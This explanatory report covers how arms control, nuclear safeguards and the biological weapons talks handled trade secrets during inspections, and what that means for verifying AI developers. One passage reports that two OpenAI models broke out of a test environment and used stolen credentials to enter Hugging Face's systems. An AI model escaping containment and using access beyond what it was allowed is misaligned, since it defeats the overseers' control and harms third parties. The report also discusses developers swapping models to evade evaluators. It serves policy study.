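# Commercial secrets and verification: what arms control, drug regulation and financial supervision did, and what could work for AI models

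## What inspectors need to know and what companies want to keep secret

Verification means checking whether a government or company keeps to a rule it has accepted. The party under inspection holds most of the evidence. A chemical weapons inspector has to walk through a chemical plant, a drug regulator has to read how a manufacturer makes its product, and in both fields companies have objected that the evidence contains trade secrets. AI developers are now in the same position, because governments and outside researchers want to check what they train and release, and the files that would show this conclusively are among the companies' most valuable assets.

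The objection that an inspection would expose trade secrets is often true, but a company with something to hide would say the same, and an inspector cannot easily tell the two cases apart. Arms control and regulation have developed legal or technical arrangements that let inspectors get an answer while the company keeps its secret. One of them, managed access, lets the inspected side conceal unrelated secrets as long as it offers another way to answer the inspector's question.

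### Trade secrets and confidential business information

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Article 39.2 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, sets out this test and lets owners stop others from acquiring, disclosing or using such information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices" (text published by TIPO, Taiwan's patent office). The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) is similar. It covers financial, scientific, technical and engineering information of every type, including processes and program code, however the owner stores it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, a page from its manual for criminal cases, calls this definition "very broad".

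Unlike a patent, a trade secret needs no registration. A company can claim that a file is a trade secret without showing it to anybody, so the claim is hard to dispute. Companies must also take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, which gives their lawyers a reason to resist even an inspector they trust. A company that lets visitors copy files without conditions may weaken its case against someone who later takes one. But the definition doesn't bar officials from looking at trade secrets, because the law is aimed at people who take or spread the information improperly.

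Confidential business information is a wider category than trade secrets. Treaties and regulations use the term for company information that an authority must protect once it has it. Production volumes or a customer list may qualify even if they would not pass the full trade secret test. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, part of the treaty that bans chemical weapons, obliges the treaty's inspectorate to "require only the minimum amount of information and data necessary" for its work. According to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, published by India's national authority for the treaty, the annex protects national security information as well as business information. Trade secret law deals mainly with theft from an owner, but most disputes about inspection are between a company and an official who already holds its information, which is the situation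 that rules on confidential business information address.

### Competitors, foreign states and lawsuits

Companies tend to present at least three different fears as a single fear of "disclosure". A measure that addresses one of them may not address the others.

The classic risk is that secrets leak to competitors. If an inspector changes jobs or an agency loses a document, a rival can save itself a year of work. Legal remedies offer some protection, because the inspector, the rival and the company usually answer to the same courts.

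They have much less power over a foreign state. Alongside its definition of a trade secret, the U.S. Code defines a "foreign agent" as any officer, employee or representative of a foreign government. A Chinese treaty inspector in an American data center would fit that description. There were already accusations of AI theft when American and Chinese officials agreed in September 2026 to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

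Companies may also want to keep information secret because it is embarrassing or exposes them to legal liability, even if it would be worth little to a rival. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, adds that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the threshold at which OpenAI's own policy promises to pause development, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. An inspector would want the logs of such an episode more than almost anything else, and handing them over would mainly expose the company to bad publicity and claims for damages.

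Trade secret law probably does not cover that risk. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, has jurors consider whether another person could obtain economic value from the disclosure or use of the information. Information that would only embarrass a company does not obviously meet that test. But embarrassing records can also have commercial value, since a record of failed experiments can save a competitor money and an incident log may show how a system works inside. Locks and confidentiality agreements cannot remove the fear of embarrassment, because an inspection that correctly reports a violation causes the harm the company fears.

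### What an AI developer has to hide

Model weights are the numbers a trained AI model consists of. Training starts from more or less random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs improve. Anyone who copies the final numbers has the model. Training records are everything that shows how the model was made: the data, the code, the settings (how fast to adjust the numbers and in what order to feed in the data), the logs of the run, and the intermediate weights that engineers save during training.

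Some of these items are more sensitive than others. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists facts that a developer could give to the public or to trusted partners before a large training run, including the expected dates, amount of computation and level of capability, and a description of the datasets. Disclosing a total can be harmless even when the log behind it contains a lot of engineering know-how. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo proposes that developers withhold model weights, training and customer data, evaluation sets and unrelated details of their infrastructure. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the view that inspection can work without this information.

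The older precedents fit model weights worst. A visitor who memorizes the temperatures and catalysts in a chemical plant has learned something valuable, but a rival still has to build a plant. A copied weight file is the product itself, and it runs on any sufficiently large set of suitable chips. The owner also cannot recall it, just as control ends with publication when developers release weights on purpose, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions that such sizes may make unauthorized copying somewhat easier to detect. That seems right for a thief who has to move the file over a monitored network, but it is less reassuring where an inspector can plug in a drive.

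Visual inspection reveals far less about an AI model than about a chemical plant, where a chemist can infer a good deal from pipes, tanks and a sample. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, points out that a person standing in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. An inspector who has a copy of the files, however, can learn everything from them.

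### Four questions

What would an inspector actually ask? Much depends on the rule in force, but four questions cover a large part of it.

**Which model is running?** Customers currently cannot tell. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a routing service may quietly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker may tamper with the text in transit, and customers cannot reliably detect either from the output alone. An inspector has the same problem with a more motivated opponent, such as a developer that gets one model approved and uses another for its internal research. The inspector only needs to know that two files, the approved model and the one in use, are identical. A cryptographic commitment (a short published value that fixes a file's content without revealing it) may be enough for that, provided something ties it to the computation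 actually being run.

**How much computation trained it?** Rules on AI often use the amount of computation as a rough stand-in for danger. Engineers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a form of bookkeeping for it. The data center keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspector checks entries, and the operator then has to show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden run. With H the total chip time, V the part the inspector has verified, r the operations a chip performs per unit of time and T the limit, the condition is

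(H − V) × r < T.

Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, and the limit for a run is 10²⁵ operations. A forbidden run then takes roughly 290,000 chip-days. Ten thousand chips supply a million chip-days in a hundred days, so the operator must account for at least 71 percent of that time to rule out a forbidden run. Unaccounted time also adds up across sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that a cheat could spread a run over many sites with, say, 5,000 chips each, and that better algorithms keep lowering the computation a given capability requires.

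**Did the developer use banned data?** A rule might exclude certain biological sequences, for example. This is the hardest of the four questions because it asks for proof that something is absent. One banned file in the training set would prove a violation, but finding none doesn't prove compliance unless the inspector also knows that the set is complete and that these data, with no additions, produced these weights. A thorough inspector would also read more for this question than for the other three, including material that belongs to customers.

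**Does a test result apply to the deployed model?** A developer could submit a weaker model for a test of dangerous abilities and release a stronger one. *Summary*, a plain-language version of Scher and Thiergart's work from MIRI, the research institute that published it, treats this swap as something a verification system has to catch. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them beforehand can train its model to pass. Even if inspectors could prove that the tested and deployed models were the same, the test might not measure the model's abilities well. In 2026, MIRI thought AI capabilities were outpacing evaluators' ability to measure them.

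In all four cases the answer would be short, but the evidence for it is a vast amount of data. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how cryptography might let one party run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result, along with grounds for believing it.

### Judging a device

Computer scientists call the party that must show compliance the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. The terms are useful because the same institution can play either role. In a domestic scheme, the company is the prover and a regulator is the verifier. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each government would verify the other country's compliance and, together with its own companies, have to prove its own. Each side also has a reason to distrust the other, since the prover may cheat and the verifier may steal commercial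 or state secrets.

So there are four questions to ask about any verification method: what the inspector learns, what else leaks, whom each side has to trust, and how a cheat could still pass. A written declaration is the simplest method. It leaks little, but the inspector learns only what the company chose to write and has to trust the company for all of it, so a company can cheat by lying. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, concludes that self-reporting does not replace external verification.

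At the other extreme, the company could hand over a full copy of the weights. This would reveal everything in them and require the company to trust the inspector and the inspector's computer security completely. The company could still cheat, because the copied file may not be the one in use, so even full disclosure does not answer the first of the inspector's questions. Counting chips in a data center works better than one might expect. The inspector learns an upper limit on the computation available there, and the company reveals little beyond the site's size and layout, though undeclared chips elsewhere would defeat the count.

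How much trust verification can rely on depends on who is being inspected. Scher and Thiergart design tools to verify compliance by well-resourced states that are trying to cheat. MIRI acknowledges in its summary that some of these tools would be overkill for domestic regulators, who oversee companies that are usually less willing to break the law.

### Why the question is pressing in 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the prospect that AI systems will soon automate AI research. It says that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop them. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories, 1,171 in one early count and more than 1,300 later, include Anthropic's chief executive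 and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. According to Nolan, a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want a neutral party that can verify that everyone is slowing down together.

The signatories are people whose files an inspector would want to see, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. This is some evidence that the developers regard inspection as a problem to solve and not just as a threat. The evidence is not strong, because the statement doesn't commit any company to open any logs, and a count that thezvi reproduces puts the signatories at about 4 percent of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI operations.

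The most direct attempt to work out what such tools would have to check between the two leading AI powers is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. The paper examines how to turn governance goals, which can't be checked as they stand, into concrete claims. In Amodo's examples, "Pace AI development" is a goal, while "this compute is only being used for inference and not training" (running finished models, not making new ones) is a claim an inspector can find true or false. Shih and colleagues sort verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, which roughly means that confidence comes from people with access, from mathematics, or from the chips and buildings where the work happens. They present the three as complementary and of varying maturity, and say that finding arrangements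 both countries could accept will take further research and testing.

Sources differ on how far off those arrangements are. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* found that many agreements look verifiable without speculative technology, and that checks on AI work in data centers could be possible within a few years of serious effort. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey from 1 December by a self-described non-expert, says the tools are not ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centers off and relying on inspectors and satellites. These two judgments are compatible, and together they imply that protecting trade secrets makes verification harder until the tools are ready. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist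 yet, but the trade secret objection aims to limit that access. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of the technical methods, does not analyze legal and commercial barriers but concedes that they may limit verification before the technical ones do.

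## Managed access in chemical and nuclear plants

Chemical companies have been subject to international inspection since April 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The treaty has 193 member countries. Its inspectorate, the OPCW in The Hague, sends teams into commercial plants because many chemicals used to make inks, pesticides and plastics can also be used to make poison gas. These inspections are probably the closest precedent for international inspections of private data centers.

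### Declarations and facility agreements

Before a routine inspection, companies tell their government what they make or use from three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and the government sends a declaration to the OPCW. Schedule 1 covers warfare agents such as sarin, while Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more civilian uses. Governments also declare plants that make other organic chemicals. In its report on the treaty's operation in 2024, OPCW (2025) counted 5,072 facilities open to inspection, 4,441 of them in this last group. Inspectors visit a small share of these facilities each year and check whether each plant does what its declaration describes.

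For the more sensitive plants, the government and the OPCW also negotiate a facility agreement, which settles in advance what inspectors may see. The American rules for these agreements are in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, published by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). An agreement has to name the areas, equipment, computers, records, data and samples that inspectors may and may not examine. The owner can help prepare for the negotiations and, as far as practicable, watch them. Schedule 2 plants get an agreement unless the owner and the OPCW both think it unnecessary, and Schedule 3 plants get one if the owner asks.

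Negotiating access in advance means that much of the argument about trade secrets takes place long before an inspector arrives. An AI developer and an inspectorate could do the same for a data center by agreeing which logs an inspector may query and which rooms stay closed to inspectors. They would have to renegotiate more often, because a developer may rebuild its training software between one model and the next, while a chemical plant may keep the same layout for decades.

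### Negotiating access to a suspected site

A facility agreement doesn't help when the suspicion concerns an undeclared building. For this case, the treaty allows any member that suspects another to request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of any site on the other's territory. The rules are in Part X of the Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

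The accusing government marks the site on a map and explains its suspicion. The host country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and nobody on the team may be a citizen of either country. The two sides may then argue for days about where the perimeter runs, but the host must let the inspectors inside no later than 108 hours after they enter the country.

Four and a half days is long enough for a host to clean up a site, so within 12 hours of the team's arrival the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves. The inspectors take over this monitoring once they reach the perimeter. They can also take air, soil and wipe samples in a band up to 50 metres wide around it, which helps because chemical residues linger. In August 2025, eight months after Syria's government fell, a sample from an undeclared Syrian site tested positive for a chemical warfare agent, according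 to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

These precautions would do little at an AI company. A developer could wipe its disks in far less than 108 hours. Inspectors also may not search people or their private cars on the way out, so someone could smuggle out a pocket-sized drive far more easily than drums of nerve agent.

Before access begins, the site's staff brief the inspectors and give them a scale map or sketch. The staff may point out equipment, documents and areas they consider sensitive and unrelated to the accusation. The inspectors then write a plan of where they want to go. For each place, the two sides negotiate how far the inspectors may enter, whether they may take samples, what the site's staff will do for them and what information the host will supply.

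Under Part X the host may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover displays, stocks and equipment, log off computers and turn off instruments that display data. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present. Chemists do this by running the instrument in "blinded mode". The host may also use what the treaty calls random selective access, opening only a certain number of buildings or rooms and letting the inspectors choose which ones. In exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to parts of the site.

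On their own, these rights would let a cheat hide almost anything. Managed access works because a host that gives less than full access must "make every reasonable effort to provide alternative means" of settling the suspicion. The same standard applies to each object it covers and each room it closes. Staff might lift part of a cover, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The host may not use its rights to conceal a violation.

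The word "reasonable" is vague, and inspectors cannot force their way in. They can only report how much access and cooperation they got, and leave other governments to draw conclusions. British experience suggests that hosts can usually offer some access. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) records the lessons that John Walker of the British Foreign Office drew from practice inspections at government sites. One was that "No building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided." Another was that when staff seemed too helpful, inspectors suspected that someone was steering them away from the parts worth inspecting.

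### An inspection at an invented ink factory

Tarnside, an invented company, makes thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and dyes. Thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2 because it can also be used to make mustard gas. Tarnside's trade secrets are its catalyst, the temperature steps that raise its yield, its customer list and an unreleased pigment in Building 4.

The routine inspection is easy because the inspectors can compare the declared tonnage with tank levels, delivery notes and shipments without needing to know the catalyst. Then a neighbouring country claims that Tarnside makes mustard gas in Building 4, which is not in the declaration, and requests a challenge inspection. Tarnside's government has to let the inspectors in, but the company wants to protect the pigment.

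| What Tarnside conceals | What the inspectors need to know | What answers the question instead |
|---|---|---|
| Screens with temperatures and feed rates | Has the reactor made mustard gas? | Wipe samples from the reactor and its drain, tested only for scheduled chemicals |
| Recipe pages in the production records | Where did the thiodiglycol go? | Weights of deliveries, stocks and shipments, which have to add up |
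| The pigment unit, under a tarpaulin | Does the tarpaulin hide equipment for filling shells? | A walk around the unit, with one side of the cover lifted |
| Customer names | Do the shipments go to real ink makers? | The full papers for a few shipments that the inspectors pick |
| The contents of 30 out of 40 storerooms | Does Tarnside store mustard gas? | Entry to ten storerooms that the inspectors pick |

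If inspectors use random selective access to check ten of Tarnside's 40 storerooms, and one room contains mustard gas, they have a 25 percent chance of finding it. If three rooms do, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (30 × 29 × 28) / (40 × 39 × 38), or about 59 percent. These odds hold only if Tarnside cannot move the drums between the choice and the visit.

The treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but a test restricted to scheduled chemicals will miss all the others. In February 2026 five European governments said they had concluded that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin that laboratories can also make and that is on none of the schedules. The OPCW's Director-General replied that any such use would count as use of a chemical weapon. Yet a plant that made epibatidine could pass the sample test in the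 table.

Tarnside can keep its recipe secret because inspectors can also find their answers in sources that don't reveal it, such as a drain or a weighbridge. An AI developer has fewer such sources. Electricity use and chip counts are two examples, but neither shows what data went into a model.

### The Confidentiality Annex

Shrouds and closed doors keep some information out of inspectors' sight, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex protects the information they do see. According to BIS's *Confidential Business Information*, the American regulation on the subject, a country that hands over information can mark it as "restricted", "protected" or "highly protected". OPCW staff get access only if they need the information for their work, and each job description states how much access to confidential material the post requires.

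Under the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex, inspectors take as little as possible away from a site. Photographs and plans that they need only for that plant can be locked up there for the next visit. Inspectors may not record unrelated information they happen to notice. The OPCW stores data, where possible, in a form that does not directly identify the plant. Its Policy on Confidentiality (OPCW, 2017) defines information so broadly that it includes samples, the dust on a filter and even an inspector's clothes.

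Staff also sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The annex separately forbids them, with no time limit, to disclose anything after they leave. Five years is short for a chemical process that may earn money for decades, but it may be long enough for model weights, because a leading model is often out of date within a year or so. Some training methods could keep their value for longer.

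Countries decide which information to mark as confidential, and they lose nothing by marking too much. The United States marks all the plant information in its declarations as at least "protected". Eight countries have declared chemical weapons since the treaty began, and the OPCW still refers to one of them only as "a State Party", because that country wants its name treated as highly protected. Its reason has more to do with embarrassment than with business. However, the Policy on Confidentiality forbids countries to use a marking to hide a violation, and it allows the Director-General to weigh the needs of verification when judging what is confidential.

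The OPCW's Director-General must investigate as soon as there is enough indication that confidentiality was breached, or whenever a member country alleges a breach. Staff who broke the rules face disciplinary measures, and in serious cases the Director-General can waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. A special commission handles disputes between a country and the OPCW. But the OPCW accepts no liability for breaches by its staff, so under the treaty alone, the company whose secret leaked bears the loss.

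Congress filled this gap for American companies with the 1998 Act, which lets them sue the U.S. government if an inspector discloses or takes their proprietary information. Once a company presents a plausible initial case, the government has to disprove it and cannot plead immunity. If the government loses, the foreigners responsible face sanctions for at least ten years, including frozen assets. In effect, the government that agreed to the inspection insures the company against disclosure and theft by inspectors. A government could insure AI developers in the same way, but the payouts would be far larger and would not undo the copying of a model.

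### What the record shows

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. It carried out 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021, and 200 in 2024. It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, although the Director-General warned that travel costs and the security situation might prevent some of the 2026 inspections.

Foreign inspectors have entered private plants thousands of times under rules that protect business secrets, and the industry has tolerated it. It is less clear whether the inspectors would catch a plant that cheated. At the 2024 rate, a plant in the largest category can expect a visit about once in 32 years. The average inspection that year took 11 inspector-days, and inspectors took and analyzed samples in only six of the 200 inspections. Their findings were mostly about paperwork. In 108 inspections they recommended that declarations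 contain more information, and in 11 they found issues that needed further attention.

There appears to be no public case of an OPCW inspector leaking a company's trade secret. This is encouraging but weak evidence that inspectors protect secrets, because both the company and the OPCW would have reasons to keep a leak quiet. Other confidentiality problems are public. OPCW (2025) counted ten errors by member governments in handling confidential information in 2024, down from 25 the year before. In February 2020 the OPCW announced that two former inspectors had broken its confidentiality rules in connection with an investigation of an attack in Douma, Syria, though the case involved no company secrets.

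Hackers may be a greater danger to commercial secrets than inspectors. The Dutch government announced in October 2018 that it had caught four Russian intelligence officers with hacking equipment next to the OPCW's headquarters. Between October 2025 and March 2026 the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 suspicious emails and one advanced malware campaign. An inspectorate that stored model weights would be a much more attractive target, which is a good reason for the rule that sensitive files stay at the site.

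No country appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. Tucker noted in 2002 that nobody had done so in the treaty's first five years, although the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations and Cuba had accused the United States. He attributed the reluctance partly to governments wanting to protect their intelligence sources and partly to fear of a retaliatory request. There were no requests in 2024 either. In March 2026, during discussion of alleged chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war, the Director-General said he had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action and could not act on his own initiative.

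Governments have tried the full rules of Part X only in exercises, mostly with teams of about ten people, while a large site might need 30. The routine system also has a known weakness, which is that it depends on honest declarations. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and left much out of its declaration. The OPCW now believes that more than 100 places may have been involved in the Syrian programme, and 19 of the 26 problems it has raised about the declaration remain unresolved.

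### The American exemptions

The United States helped write these rules and then limited how they apply to American facilities. When the Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, it attached a condition that no sample may leave the country for analysis. The 1998 Act repeats this condition and also lets the President refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United ..."

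The arms control analyst Amy Smithson had objected before the Act passed, in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998). She argued that a presidential refusal would directly contradict the duty to accept challenge inspections anywhere, and that other countries would "surely exploit these loopholes." She conceded that inspectors bring their own instruments and would rarely need an outside laboratory, but said that in those few cases the laboratory's analysis might determine whether a country had cheated. She also pointed out that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the treaty's inspection rules. The resistance came from legislators, who worried more about the secrets than the agencies and companies that held them did.

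According to Smithson, these legislators feared that inspection methods needed to catch cheats abroad would expose military and business secrets at home. Their fear was reasonable for samples, because a sample can reveal more than the inspector needs to know, and no American escort can see which tests a foreign laboratory runs on it. The OPCW's refusal to accept liability adds to the problem. But if the analysis has to take place in the United States, the decisive evidence comes from a laboratory that the accused country controls, and other governments may not believe it.

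The President's power to refuse an inspection is harder to defend. Managed access already lets a host take the measures it needs to protect national security, as long as it offers another way to settle the suspicion, and a refusal removes the duty to offer one.

Other parts of the Act fit the treaty better. An owner may turn inspectors away for any reason or none, and the government must then get a warrant from a judge. The treaty allows for constitutional limits on searches, so a refusal delays an inspection but does not prevent it. The Act also addresses companies' fear of legal liability. An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team, but officials from the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join, so a treaty visit does not double as a pollution inspection. This protection is incomplete because the BIS regulation still requires the government to pass confidential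 business information to other federal agencies that need it to enforce any law.

Both exemptions remain in force, and the President's power to refuse is now in the US Code, under *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. The same title requires the President to report to Congress every year on any company that claims to have lost trade secrets through an inspection. Smithson's prediction has hardly been tested. Nobody has requested a challenge inspection, so a government that copied the presidential refusal would have had little occasion to use it, and inspectors take so few samples that disputes about exporting them can seldom arise. Her logic still applies to an AI agreement between the United States and China, where China could also claim any exemption that the United States wrote for its own laboratories. Diplomats were already looking to the chemical treaty as a model for a biological weapons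 protocol, where the dispute over company secrets did more damage.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faced the same objection a generation earlier. It checks that countries do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian plants to weapons. Its 1972 model safeguards agreement requires it to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets.

Two clauses put this into practice. A government may keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors can read them and come back to them later, without sending a copy to the agency. This is an early case of inspection without carrying anything away. A government may also ask the IAEA to draw an accounting boundary around a secret step in a process. The inspectors then measure what crosses the boundary:

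unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose the secret step starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 2,000 and ships 1,950. It should end with 550 but has 548, so the inspectors have to judge whether measurement errors could explain the missing two kilograms. Scher and Thiergart's register of chip time works in much the same way, but it is used to find unexplained computation instead of missing uranium.

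Accounting cannot detect material that a government never declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. Under the protocol's own managed access clause, a government may ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, to maintain safety and physical security, or to prevent the spread of knowledge that would help others build weapons. The last reason also applies to AI, because the theft of a dangerous model's weights could harm many people besides its owner.

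On paper, the nuclear rule is stronger than the chemical one. Managed access must not prevent the IAEA from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that a place holds no undeclared nuclear material or activities, whereas a state hosting a chemical inspection only has to make a reasonable effort. The United States again kept an exemption, this time for activities of direct national security significance, though as a recognized nuclear-weapon state it had no duty to accept the protocol.

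### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

Commercial centrifuge plants were the hardest case. They enrich uranium in rows of fast-spinning cylinders, linked by pipes into groups called cascades. The same machines can make reactor fuel or, with different piping or repeated passes, material for a bomb. Inspectors outside the cascade hall could weigh the uranium going in and out, but they could not see whether anyone had changed the piping. The operators did not want them inside because the design of the machines was a trade secret and could help spread nuclear weapons.

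From 1980 to 1983 the countries with the technology worked on this problem with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. The countries were the United States, Japan, Australia and the three behind the European company Urenco (Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands). The project settled on "limited frequency unannounced access". Inspectors may ask to enter a cascade hall without warning, four to twelve times a year at plants up to a certain size, and the operator has to let them in within two hours. Inside, the inspectors follow an agreed route, look for changes in the piping and can measure the enrichment of the gas in the pipes.

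The two-hour limit works because an operator can cover a sensitive component in that time but cannot rebuild a cascade. Having all the competitors accept the same terms also helped, since none of them lost more secrets than its rivals. Two hours would be too long at an AI data center, where an operator could swap one model for another in minutes. Unannounced visits would be useful there only if some other measure had already secured the records against changes.

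Disputes over visibility continued after 1983. In 2004 Brazil put up panels to hide the centrifuges at its new Resende plant from IAEA inspectors, saying that it had to protect its own technology. Some outside commentators suspected that the panels hid copied European designs. After months of negotiation, Brazil kept the machines covered but let the inspectors see more of the pipes and connections, so they could check for diversion without learning whose design it was.

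The most damaging known leak of centrifuge secrets came from an insider, not an inspector. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, copied Urenco's designs and took them to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for its nuclear weapons.

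## How secrecy objections helped defeat the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union and Iraq hid weapons programmes behind ordinary commercial work, and treaty monitoring exposed neither. In 1994 the treaty's members set up the Ad Hoc Group, a negotiating forum in Geneva, to write a protocol (an additional treaty) on declarations and inspections. Delegates from more than 50 countries worked on it for six and a half years. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and one of its stated reasons was the risk to confidential business information.

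### What the draft would have required

By early 2001 delegations had filled a long draft with disputed passages in brackets, so the chairman, Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, wrote a 218-page compromise. *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) goes through it article by article. Each country would first have declared any offensive programme it had run between 1946 and when it joined the convention, and its defensive work of the past ten years. Every year it would also have declared its biodefence programme, its highest-security laboratories, work with listed germs and toxins, and certain production plants. Tóth's text left out sites of little relevance, such as high-containment laboratories with less than 100 square metres of working space.

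A new inspectorate would have visited randomly chosen sites to check that the declarations were accurate. If a declaration looked wrong or incomplete, the country that made it would have been asked about it first by letter, then at a meeting and, if necessary, during a "clarification visit". A country that suspected a violation could have asked for an investigation of a site or of an unusual outbreak of disease.

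The random visits would have been few and short. According to Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, a country would have received at most seven a year, each with up to four visitors for up to two days. The three British academics, who supported the protocol, assumed 2,500 declared sites worldwide and calculated that inspectors would visit 3.6 percent of them a year, or each site about once in 28 years on average. By comparison, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was making about 22,000 inspections a year at the time.

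Negotiators also tried to protect company secrets. They kept requests for confidential business information out of the declaration forms and copied the draft's managed access rules almost unchanged from the chemical treaty.

### Why biological secrets are harder to shield

Staff at a chemical plant can cover the screens and let an inspector swab the drain, but at a plant that grows microbes, the swab may pick up the secret itself. Drug companies engineer microbes to produce particular medicines, and a few living cells are enough to grow more. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, mentions that the DNA sequences in the microbe that makes human insulin had been valued at more than $1 billion. Such a strain is closer to a file of model weights than any other secret in the older inspection regimes, because it is small, easy to copy and does the productive work.

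A fermentation process is hard to hide for a different reason. A visitor can see much of what makes it valuable, such as an efficient arrangement of standard equipment, and the size of the tanks hints at expected sales. A company could cover some of this, but it couldn't be sure what an expert would infer from the rest.

Violations are also harder to recognize. The equipment used to make vaccines, antibiotics, beer and yogurt can also be used to make anthrax weapons. Chemical weapons matter militarily only by the ton, but a few kilograms of dried anthrax bacteria make an effective weapon, and Tucker estimated that a 50-litre fermentor could produce a deadly arsenal within weeks. Even a positive sample may prove little, because a company making a vaccine against botulinum toxin produces a large quantity of the toxin and then inactivates it. Inspectors therefore have to work out what the toxin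 was for by reading production records and research plans, which contain many of the company's secrets.

Bookkeeping works less well for organisms than for uranium because organisms multiply, but inspectors can still track the growth medium used to culture them. United Nations inspectors found that Iraq had imported 17 tons of bacterial growth medium it could not account for, which was strong circumstantial evidence of large-scale production. They found this by auditing records, under powers that the Security Council had imposed on Iraq after its defeat and that no company would accept voluntarily.

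### The drug industry's objections

The executive committee of the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main trade association of the American drug industry, endorsed the goal of a protocol in May 1996. But it warned that a protocol could expose confidential business information, damage the reputation of a company falsely accused of making biological weapons, and bring burdensome new regulation. PhRMA also feared that a hostile government might request a visit as harassment or in retaliation for an inspection of its own sites.

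According to Tucker's summary of its White Paper, PhRMA wanted inspections only after a formal accusation, and only if three-quarters of the new organization's executive council found probable cause. It also wanted the inspected company to have the final word on what was proprietary, and therefore on what inspectors could see. This last demand went further than the chemical treaty, under which the two sides negotiate access. It would have let a company with something to hide keep inspectors from learning much.

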